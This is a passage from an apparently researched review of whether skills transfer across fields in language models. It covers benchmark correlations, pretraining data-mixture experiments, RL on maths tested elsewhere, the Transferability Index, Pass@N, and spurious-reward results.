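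A general factor means that models which are better in one field tend to be better in others. Even when that factor is strong, each model can be much better in some fields than in others, because correlations don't depend on average scores. If every model's horizon in computer use were one-fiftieth of its horizon in software, every model would be much worse at computer use. But the logarithms of the two horizons would correlate perfectly, and their first principal component would account for all the variance.

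### How scores can rise together without transfer

If each developer trained separate networks for maths, law and programming and sold them under one name, no skill could transfer between the networks. Suppose each score is the sum of the developer's overall resources, which help all three networks equally, and luck, which differs for each network. If resources have a variance of 4 and luck a variance of 1, any two fields will correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A researcher would find the same general factor as in the earlier example, accounting for 87% of the variance.

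Real developers behave somewhat like this. A newer model usually has more compute, better data and better training methods in every field. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for this drop included zero.

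The spread of release dates can also explain why correlations look similar within and between fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. Some of these benchmarks include models released years apart. A model from 2025 will score higher than one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores on benchmarks that span many years tend to correlate even if the benchmarks measure quite different skills.

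Skills could also transfer a great deal without strengthening the general factor. If training on maths added ten points to every model's score in law, the correlations would not change, because they depend only on differences between models.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for its results, either of which would produce a general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

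Epoch calls the second component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Models that score high on it tend to be good at agent tasks and weak at vision and advanced maths. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

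The evidence is weak, because the second component was barely larger than random data would produce and the five Claude models date from 2024 and 2025. The negative weights on maths also don't show that training for agent work made Claude worse at maths. PCA requires the second component's weights to be at right angles to the first's, which are all positive, so some of the second's have to be negative.

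### Comparisons that would say more

A better test would compare models trained with equal compute. If skills don't transfer, compute used for maths is not available for law, so models that are better at one should tend to be worse at the other. If models with equal compute still tended to be good at both or bad at both, differences in compute could not be the reason. Better data or more skilled engineers could be, so researchers would need to match those as well.

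Existing studies control only imperfectly for the compute used to train each model. Kearns removed the effect of model size from scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explained part of the correlation, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they learned from. Zhu adjusted for both compute and release date, which lowered the first factor's share of the variance by 9.3 points, but had compute figures for only 58 models because developers of frontier models rarely publish them. A researcher could also use the lines that Ruan and colleagues fitted for each model family to calculate the scores expected at a given level of compute, and then check whether families trained mostly on code do better than expected at reasoning in ordinary language.

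Epoch suggests testing models on tasks unlikely to have been in their training, and checking whether the scores match what the general factor predicts. This would show fairly well whether scores rise together because of a shared underlying ability or because developers train models in many fields at once. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are new to them.

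Researchers can also save copies of one model during training and test each copy in every field, which removes the differences between developers. This doesn't help much while the model is learning from a mixture of fields, since all its scores would rise anyway. It is more useful when a stage of training covers only one field, as in the Qwen-AgentWorld experiment, where training on command lines also raised scores on search and software engineering. Even then, researchers need to train a second copy for just as long on something else, to check whether any further training would have had the same effect.

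## Experiments that change what a model learns first

Published scores are hard to interpret because models differ in many ways. Controlled pretraining experiments remove most of these differences. Researchers train the same network several times from scratch, vary one part of the training data, such as the share of code, and test each version on other tasks. In these experiments, training on one kind of data often improves some other skills but usually makes others worse.

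### Why the total amount of data matters

Suppose a baseline model trains on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. If researchers add 50 billion tokens of code, the new model trains on 50% more data and may improve for that reason alone. If they instead keep the total at 100 billion, the code replaces half of the text, and any drop in performance may come from the missing text.

In an early experiment, reported in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a model with 2.6 billion weights trained on both code and text beat a text-only model of the same size on most reasoning tasks. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) that the first model was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the second on only about 26.5 billion, so the extra data may explain some of the gain.

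Petty and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, using networks with 374 million weights and five random starts for each mixture. In one, they fixed the total at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from 0% to 90%. In the other, they kept the text at 132 billion tokens and added as much as 132 billion tokens of code. They also trained text-only models on the larger totals to measure the effect of more data without code.

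Code helped in both designs when the model had to turn sentences into logical formulas. On the harder cases in one such test, the fitted line predicts that accuracy rises by 14.7 percentage points as code goes from 0% to 100% of a fixed total. Arithmetic also improved, though with a fixed total it peaked at 40% to 50% code. Other skills got worse in both designs, including rewriting active sentences as passive ones, working out what a speaker implies, and general knowledge, so missing text can't fully explain the losses. Across all multiple-choice tasks, with the total fixed, code made the effects more extreme without significantly changing the average.

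### Code and reasoning in ordinary language

The best-known claim that code improves reasoning comes from *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the AI company Cohere. They trained models with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, varying only the share of code. Compared with a text-only model, a model trained on 25% code was 3.4% better at reasoning in ordinary language and 3.4% worse on world knowledge. At 75% code, reasoning held up but world knowledge was 31% lower. A model trained only on code was 18.3% worse at reasoning.

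The study's headline gain of 8.2% in reasoning comes from a different recipe, in which the model trained first on an equal mix of code and text and then mostly on text. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text gained 8.8% over one trained on 400 billion tokens of text. The order of the data therefore seems to matter as well as the proportions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports something similar for maths. A model trained on code and then maths scored 21.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 20.5% after maths alone and 17.6% when the two were mixed. However, the maths-only model had trained on 400 billion fewer tokens.

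A larger experiment challenges the claim. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 10 trillion tokens and separated pure code from documents that mix code with explanation. They trained one model on the full collection and another on a version that replaced only the pure code with more of everything else. The model trained on the full collection scored 14.38% lower on maths, on average, than the one trained without pure code. The two models scored almost the same on GSM8K, but on MATH, a harder test, the model trained with pure code scored 22.64% lower.

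Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models. Two were mixtures of experts, networks that use only some of their parts for each token, and two were dense networks, which use every part. Each cell gives the score with pure code, then without it:

| Model | Average over maths tests | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 32 experts | 36.2 / 38.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |
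| Mixture of 16 experts | 31.6 / 32.9 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion weights | 45.1 / 46.6 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion weights | 20.1 / 25.1 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 |

Pure code lowered the average and the MATH500 score in all four models. But it raised the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, whereas in the main experiment that score fell by 47%. Maths data also had inconsistent effects on programming. It lowered scores on CruxEval, a test of predicting what code does, by 17.3% in the main experiment but raised them in all four other models.

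These results conflict with the Cohere study less than they appear to. Aryabumi and colleagues counted web formats such as Markdown and HTML as code, and these contain a lot of ordinary writing. Zhao and colleagues kept mixed documents in both of their conditions, so they measured only the effect of adding pure code. They also replaced the missing code with more of all the other data, so the model without code was trained on more maths. Some of the harm they attribute to code is probably due to the other model having less maths data.

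Zhao and colleagues think the useful ingredient is visible step-by-step structure, which often comes with code. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the layout of code, used it to find similarly structured maths texts, and replaced other maths data with them. Maths scores rose by 17.56% on average, although scores on the GSM8K maths test fell by 6.29%, and programming barely changed. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), adding varied reasoning examples to a pretraining run of 1 trillion tokens improved maths by 28.4% and code by 9%. Both results are probably closer to near than far transfer, because the added material resembled the tests. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) found that fine-tuning finished models on code improved reasoning most when the code was of intermediate complexity, though some models and some test scores did not improve.

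Another approach estimates these effects from models that already exist. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and data:

loss = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the error that no amount of either would remove. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) let β depend on the mix of data and fitted the formula to 52 open models. On a programming test, β was 0.45 for one full mixture and 0.18 with the code removed, so doubling the data would cut the last term by 27% with code and 12% without it. Maths data was associated with faster progress on programming than code was, and code seemed to help most alongside maths or science.

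These are only associations, so Hamidieh and colleagues trained small models on mixtures that their formula predicted would be good or bad. The good mixture beat the bad one on all three target tests at both sizes, 30 million and 150 million weights. But at the smaller size, an equal mix of all fields beat the mixture predicted to be best for following instructions. The experiment also used only the estimated effects of single fields, so it did not test whether code and maths help more together.

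### Transfer between human languages

Languages offer a cleaner test, because researchers can use the same kind of text and the same measure of error for each one. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion weights. To measure whether Spanish helps French, for example, they trained one model on 42 billion tokens of French and another on equal parts French and Spanish. They then counted how many tokens, T billion, the bilingual model needed to match the French-only model's error on French:

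transfer score = (84 − T) / 42

If T is 84, the bilingual model has read 42 billion tokens of French, and Spanish has neither helped nor hurt. If T is 63, the model needed only 31.5 billion tokens of French, and the score is +0.5. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 language pairs this way and used other training signals to estimate the remaining pairs in a table of 38 languages.

Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, which suggests that the languages in a typical pair interfered with each other. A shared script may help because the model can reuse its internal representations of word pieces. Except among closely related languages, whether one language helped another didn't predict whether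 the second helped the first.

Much of the interference comes from limited capacity, a problem known as the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues extended the scaling law to a model that learns K languages, with D now the data per language:

loss = L∞ + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^−0.04/D^β

With four times as many languages, the term for model size grows by about 16% and the term for data shrinks by about 5%. To keep every language at its old level, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total, or about 32% less data per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to size times data, so it would rise to 3.84 times the original. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the original compute. By this estimate, transfer roughly offsets the interference, and the single model takes about 4% less compute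 than the four separate ones.

Languages with little data have more to gain from starting with a multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues found that, for a model meant for one language, this was usually better than starting from random weights if the developer could train on fewer than 144 billion further tokens. Above 283 billion, starting from random weights was better.

Other experiments disagree about whether adding languages hurts a model's performance on the ones it already covers. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), adding languages did not hurt English as long as the amount of English stayed the same. But in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read text as images, adding languages lowered results for the original four languages on all five benchmarks, even with the data per language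 fixed. A larger model trained on all the languages beat every smaller one. It would probably have done better with fewer languages too, so the result shows that more capacity can make up for the interference, but not that the extra languages helped.

### Text, images and sound

When a model learns from several media, they also compete for its capacity. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews a 2023 formula in which two media compete less as the model and its data grow, while the benefit of learning them together stays constant. Large enough models should therefore gain from learning both together. Researchers have since trained 457 image-and-text models and found signs of a similar threshold.

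More recent estimates are less encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) reports that text and vision interfere with each other, while audio has almost no effect on either. Repeating images or audio also soon stops helping, which matters because developers have less good material of these kinds than text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) tracks errors on text and on mixed media separately to estimate how much extra compute a combined model needs to match a text-only one. Both studies measure how well a model predicts its data, but training on images could make a model slightly worse at predicting text and still improve its answers to questions about space or movement.

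### Robots that learn from other bodies

Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to transfer skills from other robots and from videos of people. Most of these experiments start with a model pretrained on images and language and change what it learns next.

Transfer between similar robots can be almost complete. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a model trained on a six-jointed UR3 arm succeeded in 63.9% of attempts on that arm and 62.2% on a seven-jointed Flexiv arm. The model chose positions for the robot's hand instead of angles for its joints, which made transfer easier. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports much less transfer with a different design. On a table-clearing task, training on human demonstrations gave 25% success, compared with 65% for demonstrations on the robot itself. Data from another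 robot helped about as much as human data.

Human video works best as a supplement to robot data. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), adding human video raised success by about 20 percentage points on average, but robots trained only on human video succeeded about 20% of the time. Five demonstrations on the target robot raised success from 26% to 42% with human video, and from 6% to 23% without it. The two kinds of data seem to teach different things, since each added a similar amount with or without the other.

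Video of people may be nearly as useful as video from a robot's own camera. In *Ego-CEVR* (2026), ten hours of either kind of video raised the success rate at pouring water from 60% to 65%. Some failures also happen because the model loses track of its instructions. *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (2026) fed the instruction into the network repeatedly, and the model's score on skills learned from people rose from 62.7 to 83.3.

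### Artificial worlds with known contents

Some researchers generate all of a model's training data themselves, so that they know every fact and rule it contains and which tests are new to the model.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses artificial problems built from elementary operations, whose reasoning a program can check step by step. The researchers varied how often a setting appeared in pretraining and then applied RL. RL reliably transferred a skill to a rarely seen setting only if pretraining had included at least a small amount of that setting. GURU, a set of RL experiments on real tasks, also found that fields common in pretraining gained most. In the first study, adding a training stage between pretraining and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems, with compute held equal.

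This requirement may not apply when later training covers the test material thoroughly. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), networks trained only on large sets of worked answers, without pretraining, did surprisingly well on hard maths and code, but the tests closely resembled the training data. Earlier training seems to matter most when a model has to handle problems unlike those in its later training.

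Training on artificial data can also help models learn real text. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models with up to 1.3 billion weights first trained on sequences produced by simple algorithms. These sequences made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the data, but the models later learned ordinary language, code and maths better than models trained in the usual way. This is one of the clearest cases of far transfer, because the sequences contain no facts about any of those subjects. The effect may be fragile, though. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tried a similar method in several languages and found that the gains depended heavily on the particular training run and details of the setup.

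### The gap in scale

Training compute, measured in operations, is roughly 6 × weights × tokens. Aryabumi and colleagues trained their largest models, which have 2.8 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, which works out to about 7 × 10²¹ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold about 1,500 times higher, 10²⁵ operations, to identify the most capable general models. Many of the other experiments are even smaller. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which trains models on records of a game, covers a thousandfold range of compute but stops at 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

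Interference may shrink with scale. It does in the formulas for languages and for combined media, and *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change between models with 240 million and 1 billion weights. Data that improved one benchmark often hurt others of the same kind in the smaller models, but such benchmarks tended to improve together in the larger ones. However, Aryabumi and colleagues found that the trade-off between writing code and handling ordinary language grew in larger models. Small experiments therefore can't reliably predict even the direction of every effect at the frontier.

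Later training can also change which pretraining mixture works best. Fan and colleagues compared nine mixtures before and after supervised fine-tuning. For the larger models, the average correlation between the mixtures' scores at the two stages was 0.59, so a mixture that scored better after pretraining often, but not always, scored better after fine-tuning. Frontier models go through much more post-training than this, including RL in many fields.

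## Experiments that train on one kind of reasoning and test on others

Researchers can also test for transfer by taking a pretrained model, training it further in one field, usually with reinforcement learning (RL), and then testing it in others. This costs much less than training from scratch, so university teams can use models with up to 32 billion weights. In some experiments, training on maths also improved a model's performance in science, programming and conversation, while in others it made the model worse at most things outside maths. Much of this difference comes from which model researchers started with and how they measured the gains.

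### Maths training and the Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with an audit of more than 20 published models tuned for reasoning. They sorted 12 tests into three groups: maths, other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning), and "non-reasoning" tasks (such as conversation and following instructions). Most models that were good at maths showed no matching gain in other fields. Models tuned with RL did better outside maths than those trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), whatever their size or family.

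Published models differ in more than their tuning method, so Huan and colleagues also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on maths alone. The SFT copy learned from correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, and the RL copy received a reward for each correct final answer to the same problems.

To compare the results, they defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the base model's score, and the index compares the average relative gain elsewhere with the average in maths:

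index = 100% × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on maths tests)

An index of 50% means that the other scores rose half as much as the maths scores, in proportion to where they started. A negative index means that they fell while maths improved. On non-reasoning tasks, the RL model had an index of +29.3% and the SFT model −41.2%. The scores behind these figures are:

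| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL | Relative gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | +182% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | +9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | +1% |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | +14% |

The relative gains in the last column average 51.6%. The RL model's maths scores rose by 175.9% on average, largely because two of the four maths tests started at 13% or lower. Dividing 51.6 by 175.9 gives the published index of 29.3%. Most of the index comes from CoQA, where the score rose by 18.2 points from a base of 10. That rise counts almost 20 times as much in the index as the 6.3-point rise on MC-TACO. Without CoQA, the average relative gain falls to 8.2% and the index to 4.6%.

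The index for other reasoning tasks has the same problem. Huan and colleagues report it as 79.6%, although the scores in their table give about 84%. It falls to 15% without ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored 10.7 and the RL model 65.4. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the same base model scored 54.3 on ACPBench, probably because of a different prompt or a different way of reading the answers. Most of the apparent gain in planning may therefore come from how Huan and colleagues tested the base model.

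A small gain in maths can also distort the index. Huan and colleagues trained a second SFT model on shorter solutions, without the teacher's long reasoning. Its non-reasoning scores fell by 45% on average, compared with 65% for the first SFT model. Yet its index was −250.2%, about six times worse than the first model's, because its maths scores had risen by only 18%.

The losses after SFT may also be partly an artefact of grading. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the SFT model often answered in a format the grader couldn't parse. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, two quite different models both scored zero on HaluEval after similar SFT. Such answers are still a problem for anyone who needs a usable response, but they don't show that the model lost knowledge.

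Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths with either SFT or RL, then tested narrower skills such as calculating, listing all cases and finding errors. RL kept these skills in balance, while SFT improved one or two and pushed others below the base model's level. Both kinds of training transferred weakly to non-reasoning tasks. That weak transfer fits an index near 5% better than one near 29%.

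### Fields that gain from training elsewhere

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer between six fields: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in a dataset called GURU. For the transfer experiment, they drew 3,000 problems from each field and trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on each set. They also trained one copy of each model on all 18,000 problems.

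Maths, code and science scores rose when the model trained on other fields. Logic, simulation and table scores improved little unless the model trained on the same field. Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining, which includes a lot of maths, code and science. *When Domains Interact* found a similar pattern with the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on any of the study's four fields improved maths, and training on other fields improved science somewhat, but logic improved only with training on logic.

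Within maths and code, training on other fields improved scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones such as the AIME maths competition. Training on harder problems could also raise scores on one test while lowering them on another. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model on harder maths problems instead of problems of mixed difficulty, it scored 21.7 instead of 15.8 on AIME 2024, but 73.1 instead of 82.3 on HumanEval, a test of simple programming.

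Maths training may do little to help a model with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. GURU-7B, one of the larger GURU models trained on the full collection, scored 39.4% on Zebra Puzzles, which ask the solver to work out who lives where from a list of clues. Three published models that other teams trained from the same base, mostly on maths and science, scored 1% or less.

The mixed copies, trained on all 18,000 problems, generally matched or beat the single-field copies in the latter's own fields. They were trained on no more maths problems than the maths-only copies, but on six times as many problems in total. Cheng and colleagues also chose the saved version from each run by its average score across all the tests, which favours a model trained on every field.

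RL on code or science may improve maths in these models because almost any RL does. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on ordinary chat prompts, with another model judging the answers, improved maths and code nearly as much as RL on maths problems did. This suggests the model was probably capable of most of that maths already. Improvement on open-ended tasks was harder to get. It required a judging model instead of a check for correct answers, and it was larger when the training prompts were more open-ended.

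Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, found large gains between types of puzzle. Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs that generate fresh problems and check the answers. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already tuned to follow instructions, on one category at a time and repeated each evaluation over three runs:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
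|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Cognition (such as number patterns) | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Algebra | ARC (abstract grid puzzles) | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The model can't have memorised the answers, because the programs generate new problems, but the gains are still hard to interpret. In a separate experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues held out one task from the category the model trained on, and the gains on that task were smaller, ranging from 2.0 points in cognition to 11.7 in algebra. Training on games raised the score on a held-out game from zero to 3.3%, yet it raised the algebra score by 21.8 points. A model that has barely learned to play games has few game-playing skills to transfer. It may instead have learned something useful in every category,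 such as working step by step or giving its answer in the required form, which earned a bonus during training.

The gains also depended on the model. After training on Reasoning Gym's maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on the MATH test. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model of about the same size, improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%, which could be chance.

### Losses outside the training field

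Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, were more pessimistic. They compared 18 published RL models with the models they came from on 16 tests in maths, programming and subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Scores rose by 2.9 points on average in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere.

Results varied very widely around these averages. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training fields. Three lost more than 23 points each, while one gained 24. Eight models got worse even in the fields they had trained on, so some of the training was unsuccessful and provides little evidence about transfer.

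Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment on a 1.5-billion-weight model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained one copy on maths, one on code and one on questions that need broader knowledge, using 40,000 problems for each. None of the three improved significantly outside its own field when all the outside tests were taken together. The maths copy gained 3.1 points in maths and lost 1.8 elsewhere. The gap between the gains inside and outside maths widened at first, then levelled off after about one pass through the data.

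In this experiment, maths training improved programming, and training on knowledge questions improved maths. But the copy of the model trained on knowledge questions got significantly worse at answering them. Hu and colleagues suggest that the looser reasoning used for knowledge questions contains the elements of structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that maths is easy to improve with almost any RL, as the GURU results also suggest.

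Hu and colleagues also repeated the maths training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 points elsewhere. They treat this as the same result because the gap was again about five points. But a small gain outside maths is different from a loss, especially for a developer who wants to know whether maths training harms a model's other abilities.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested directly whether the starting model matters. The researchers took 48,000 of the maths problems that Huan and colleagues had used and gave identical RL training to two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. On eight of 14 tests outside maths, one model improved and the other got worse. Each cell shows the score before and after training:

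| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
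| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 outside tests and Gemma on four. Gemma also improved much less at maths, so its results are weaker evidence of how better maths affects other skills. On some tests the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, but by so little that the difference could easily be chance. On a medical test, for example, Qwen rose 0.9 points and Gemma fell 0.5. The opposite results in planning, tool use and common sense are harder to attribute to chance.

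The Qwen results also conflict with those of Huan and colleagues, although both studies used the same base model, source of problems and basic RL method. Scores on IFEval and HaluEval rose slightly after Huan and colleagues trained the model, but here they fell by 6.6 and 6.7 points. The Transferability Index again depends mostly on CoQA. It is about 125% for the four non-reasoning tests but about −1% without CoQA, which means the average effect of maths training on the other three tests was close to zero. (This calculation uses a maths test called OMEGA in place of the original OlympiadBench.)

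Differences in the starting models may explain much of the conflict between studies. Huan and colleagues and the GURU team started with models that had only been pretrained and could not yet reliably answer questions in a set format. The models Hu and colleagues used could already do this, as could Gemma-3-12B-IT, so they had less to gain from learning how to answer. Reasoning Gym doesn't fit this explanation well, because it found large gains in a model that could already follow instructions.

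### One attempt or a thousand

A higher score can mean that a model solves new problems or that it more reliably solves those it could sometimes solve before. To separate the two, researchers let the model try each problem many times. Pass@N is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in N attempts:

Pass@N = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is one in 1,000 for some problem, the model will almost certainly fail in one attempt, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while Pass@1024 comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

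In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, maths training usually raised Pass@1 in maths (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) but lowered Pass@1024 (the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts). On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen's Pass@1 rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, while its Pass@1024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, or from 27 problems to 25.

The opposite happened on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym puzzle about moving boxes to their targets. Maths training raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its Pass@1024 rose from 16.0% to 30.0%. Measuring only Pass@1 would make maths training look harmful to Gemma, even though it nearly doubled the share of puzzles Gemma could solve with enough tries.

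A rise in Pass@1024 still doesn't prove that a model has learned a new skill. If training raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 64%. The model could already solve the problem before training, but only very rarely. The paper also proves that RL can widen or narrow the range of solved problems in this way without adding new strategies.

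The researchers looked directly for new strategies by comparing solutions to 240 questions before and after maths training. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, down from 3.24 before training. But 12.7% of its answers used an approach that the base model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster method called binary search. The base model might also have used binary search if given a thousand attempts.

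Results vary in other fields too. Cheng and colleagues found that GURU-7B solved more AIME problems than its base model when both had few attempts, but the base model caught up at 64 attempts. The 32-billion-weight base model never caught up with the larger GURU model. On Zebra Puzzles, both GURU models solved puzzles that their base models did not. This is some of the better evidence that training can add new skills, but the GURU models' training included Zebra Puzzles.

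Lucky guesses also make Pass@N unreliable when N is large. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random will almost certainly pick the right one within 1,024 attempts. The Qwen base model scored 100% on GPQA by this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### What a gain may consist of

If maths training raises a model's science score, the model may have learned a new way of reasoning. It may also have had the ability already and now use it more often. It may only have learned to put its answer where the grader looks for it. Or the test questions may have been in its pretraining data, and the training made it better at recalling the answers. Only the first explanation involves the transfer of a newly learned skill, though the second may still be useful to a developer.

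Answer format can account for a large share of a gain. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. On MATH-500, a separate set of 500 maths problems, the base model scored 13%, largely because it did not follow the required answer template. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the template and raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. Comparing only the first and last scores would hide the fact that 42 of the 52 points gained came during the stage that taught the template.

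The choice of baseline matters in the same way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with a tool for running code, then tested it on science and general questions. The trained model averaged 53.2% on three such tests. The original model averaged 44.7% when it answered normally and 38.7% when it had to use the tool format, which it hadn't been trained on. The gain is 8.5 or 14.5 points, depending on the comparison. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat the base model with a better prompt, which requires no further training.

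In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems but assigned the rewards at random. Its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding the model only for its answer format raised the score by 13.8 points, and rewarding certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the model can't have learned any maths from them.

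*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, notes that Meta's Llama models and the open model OLMo 2 gained little from random rewards or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. It describes three competing explanations and says the question is open.

The first explanation is that the training method strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. GRPO, the RL method in most of these experiments, limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, training stops pushing a token upwards once it has risen from 1% to 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100%. *Spurious Rewards* explains that this can amplify habits from pretraining even when the rewards are uninformative. Qwen often reasons by writing code, and answers that do this tend to be more accurate on MATH-500. According to Interconnects'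 *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards.

The second explanation is leaked test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed no problems. The team also generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, only correct rewards produced steady gains, and random rewards made training unstable.

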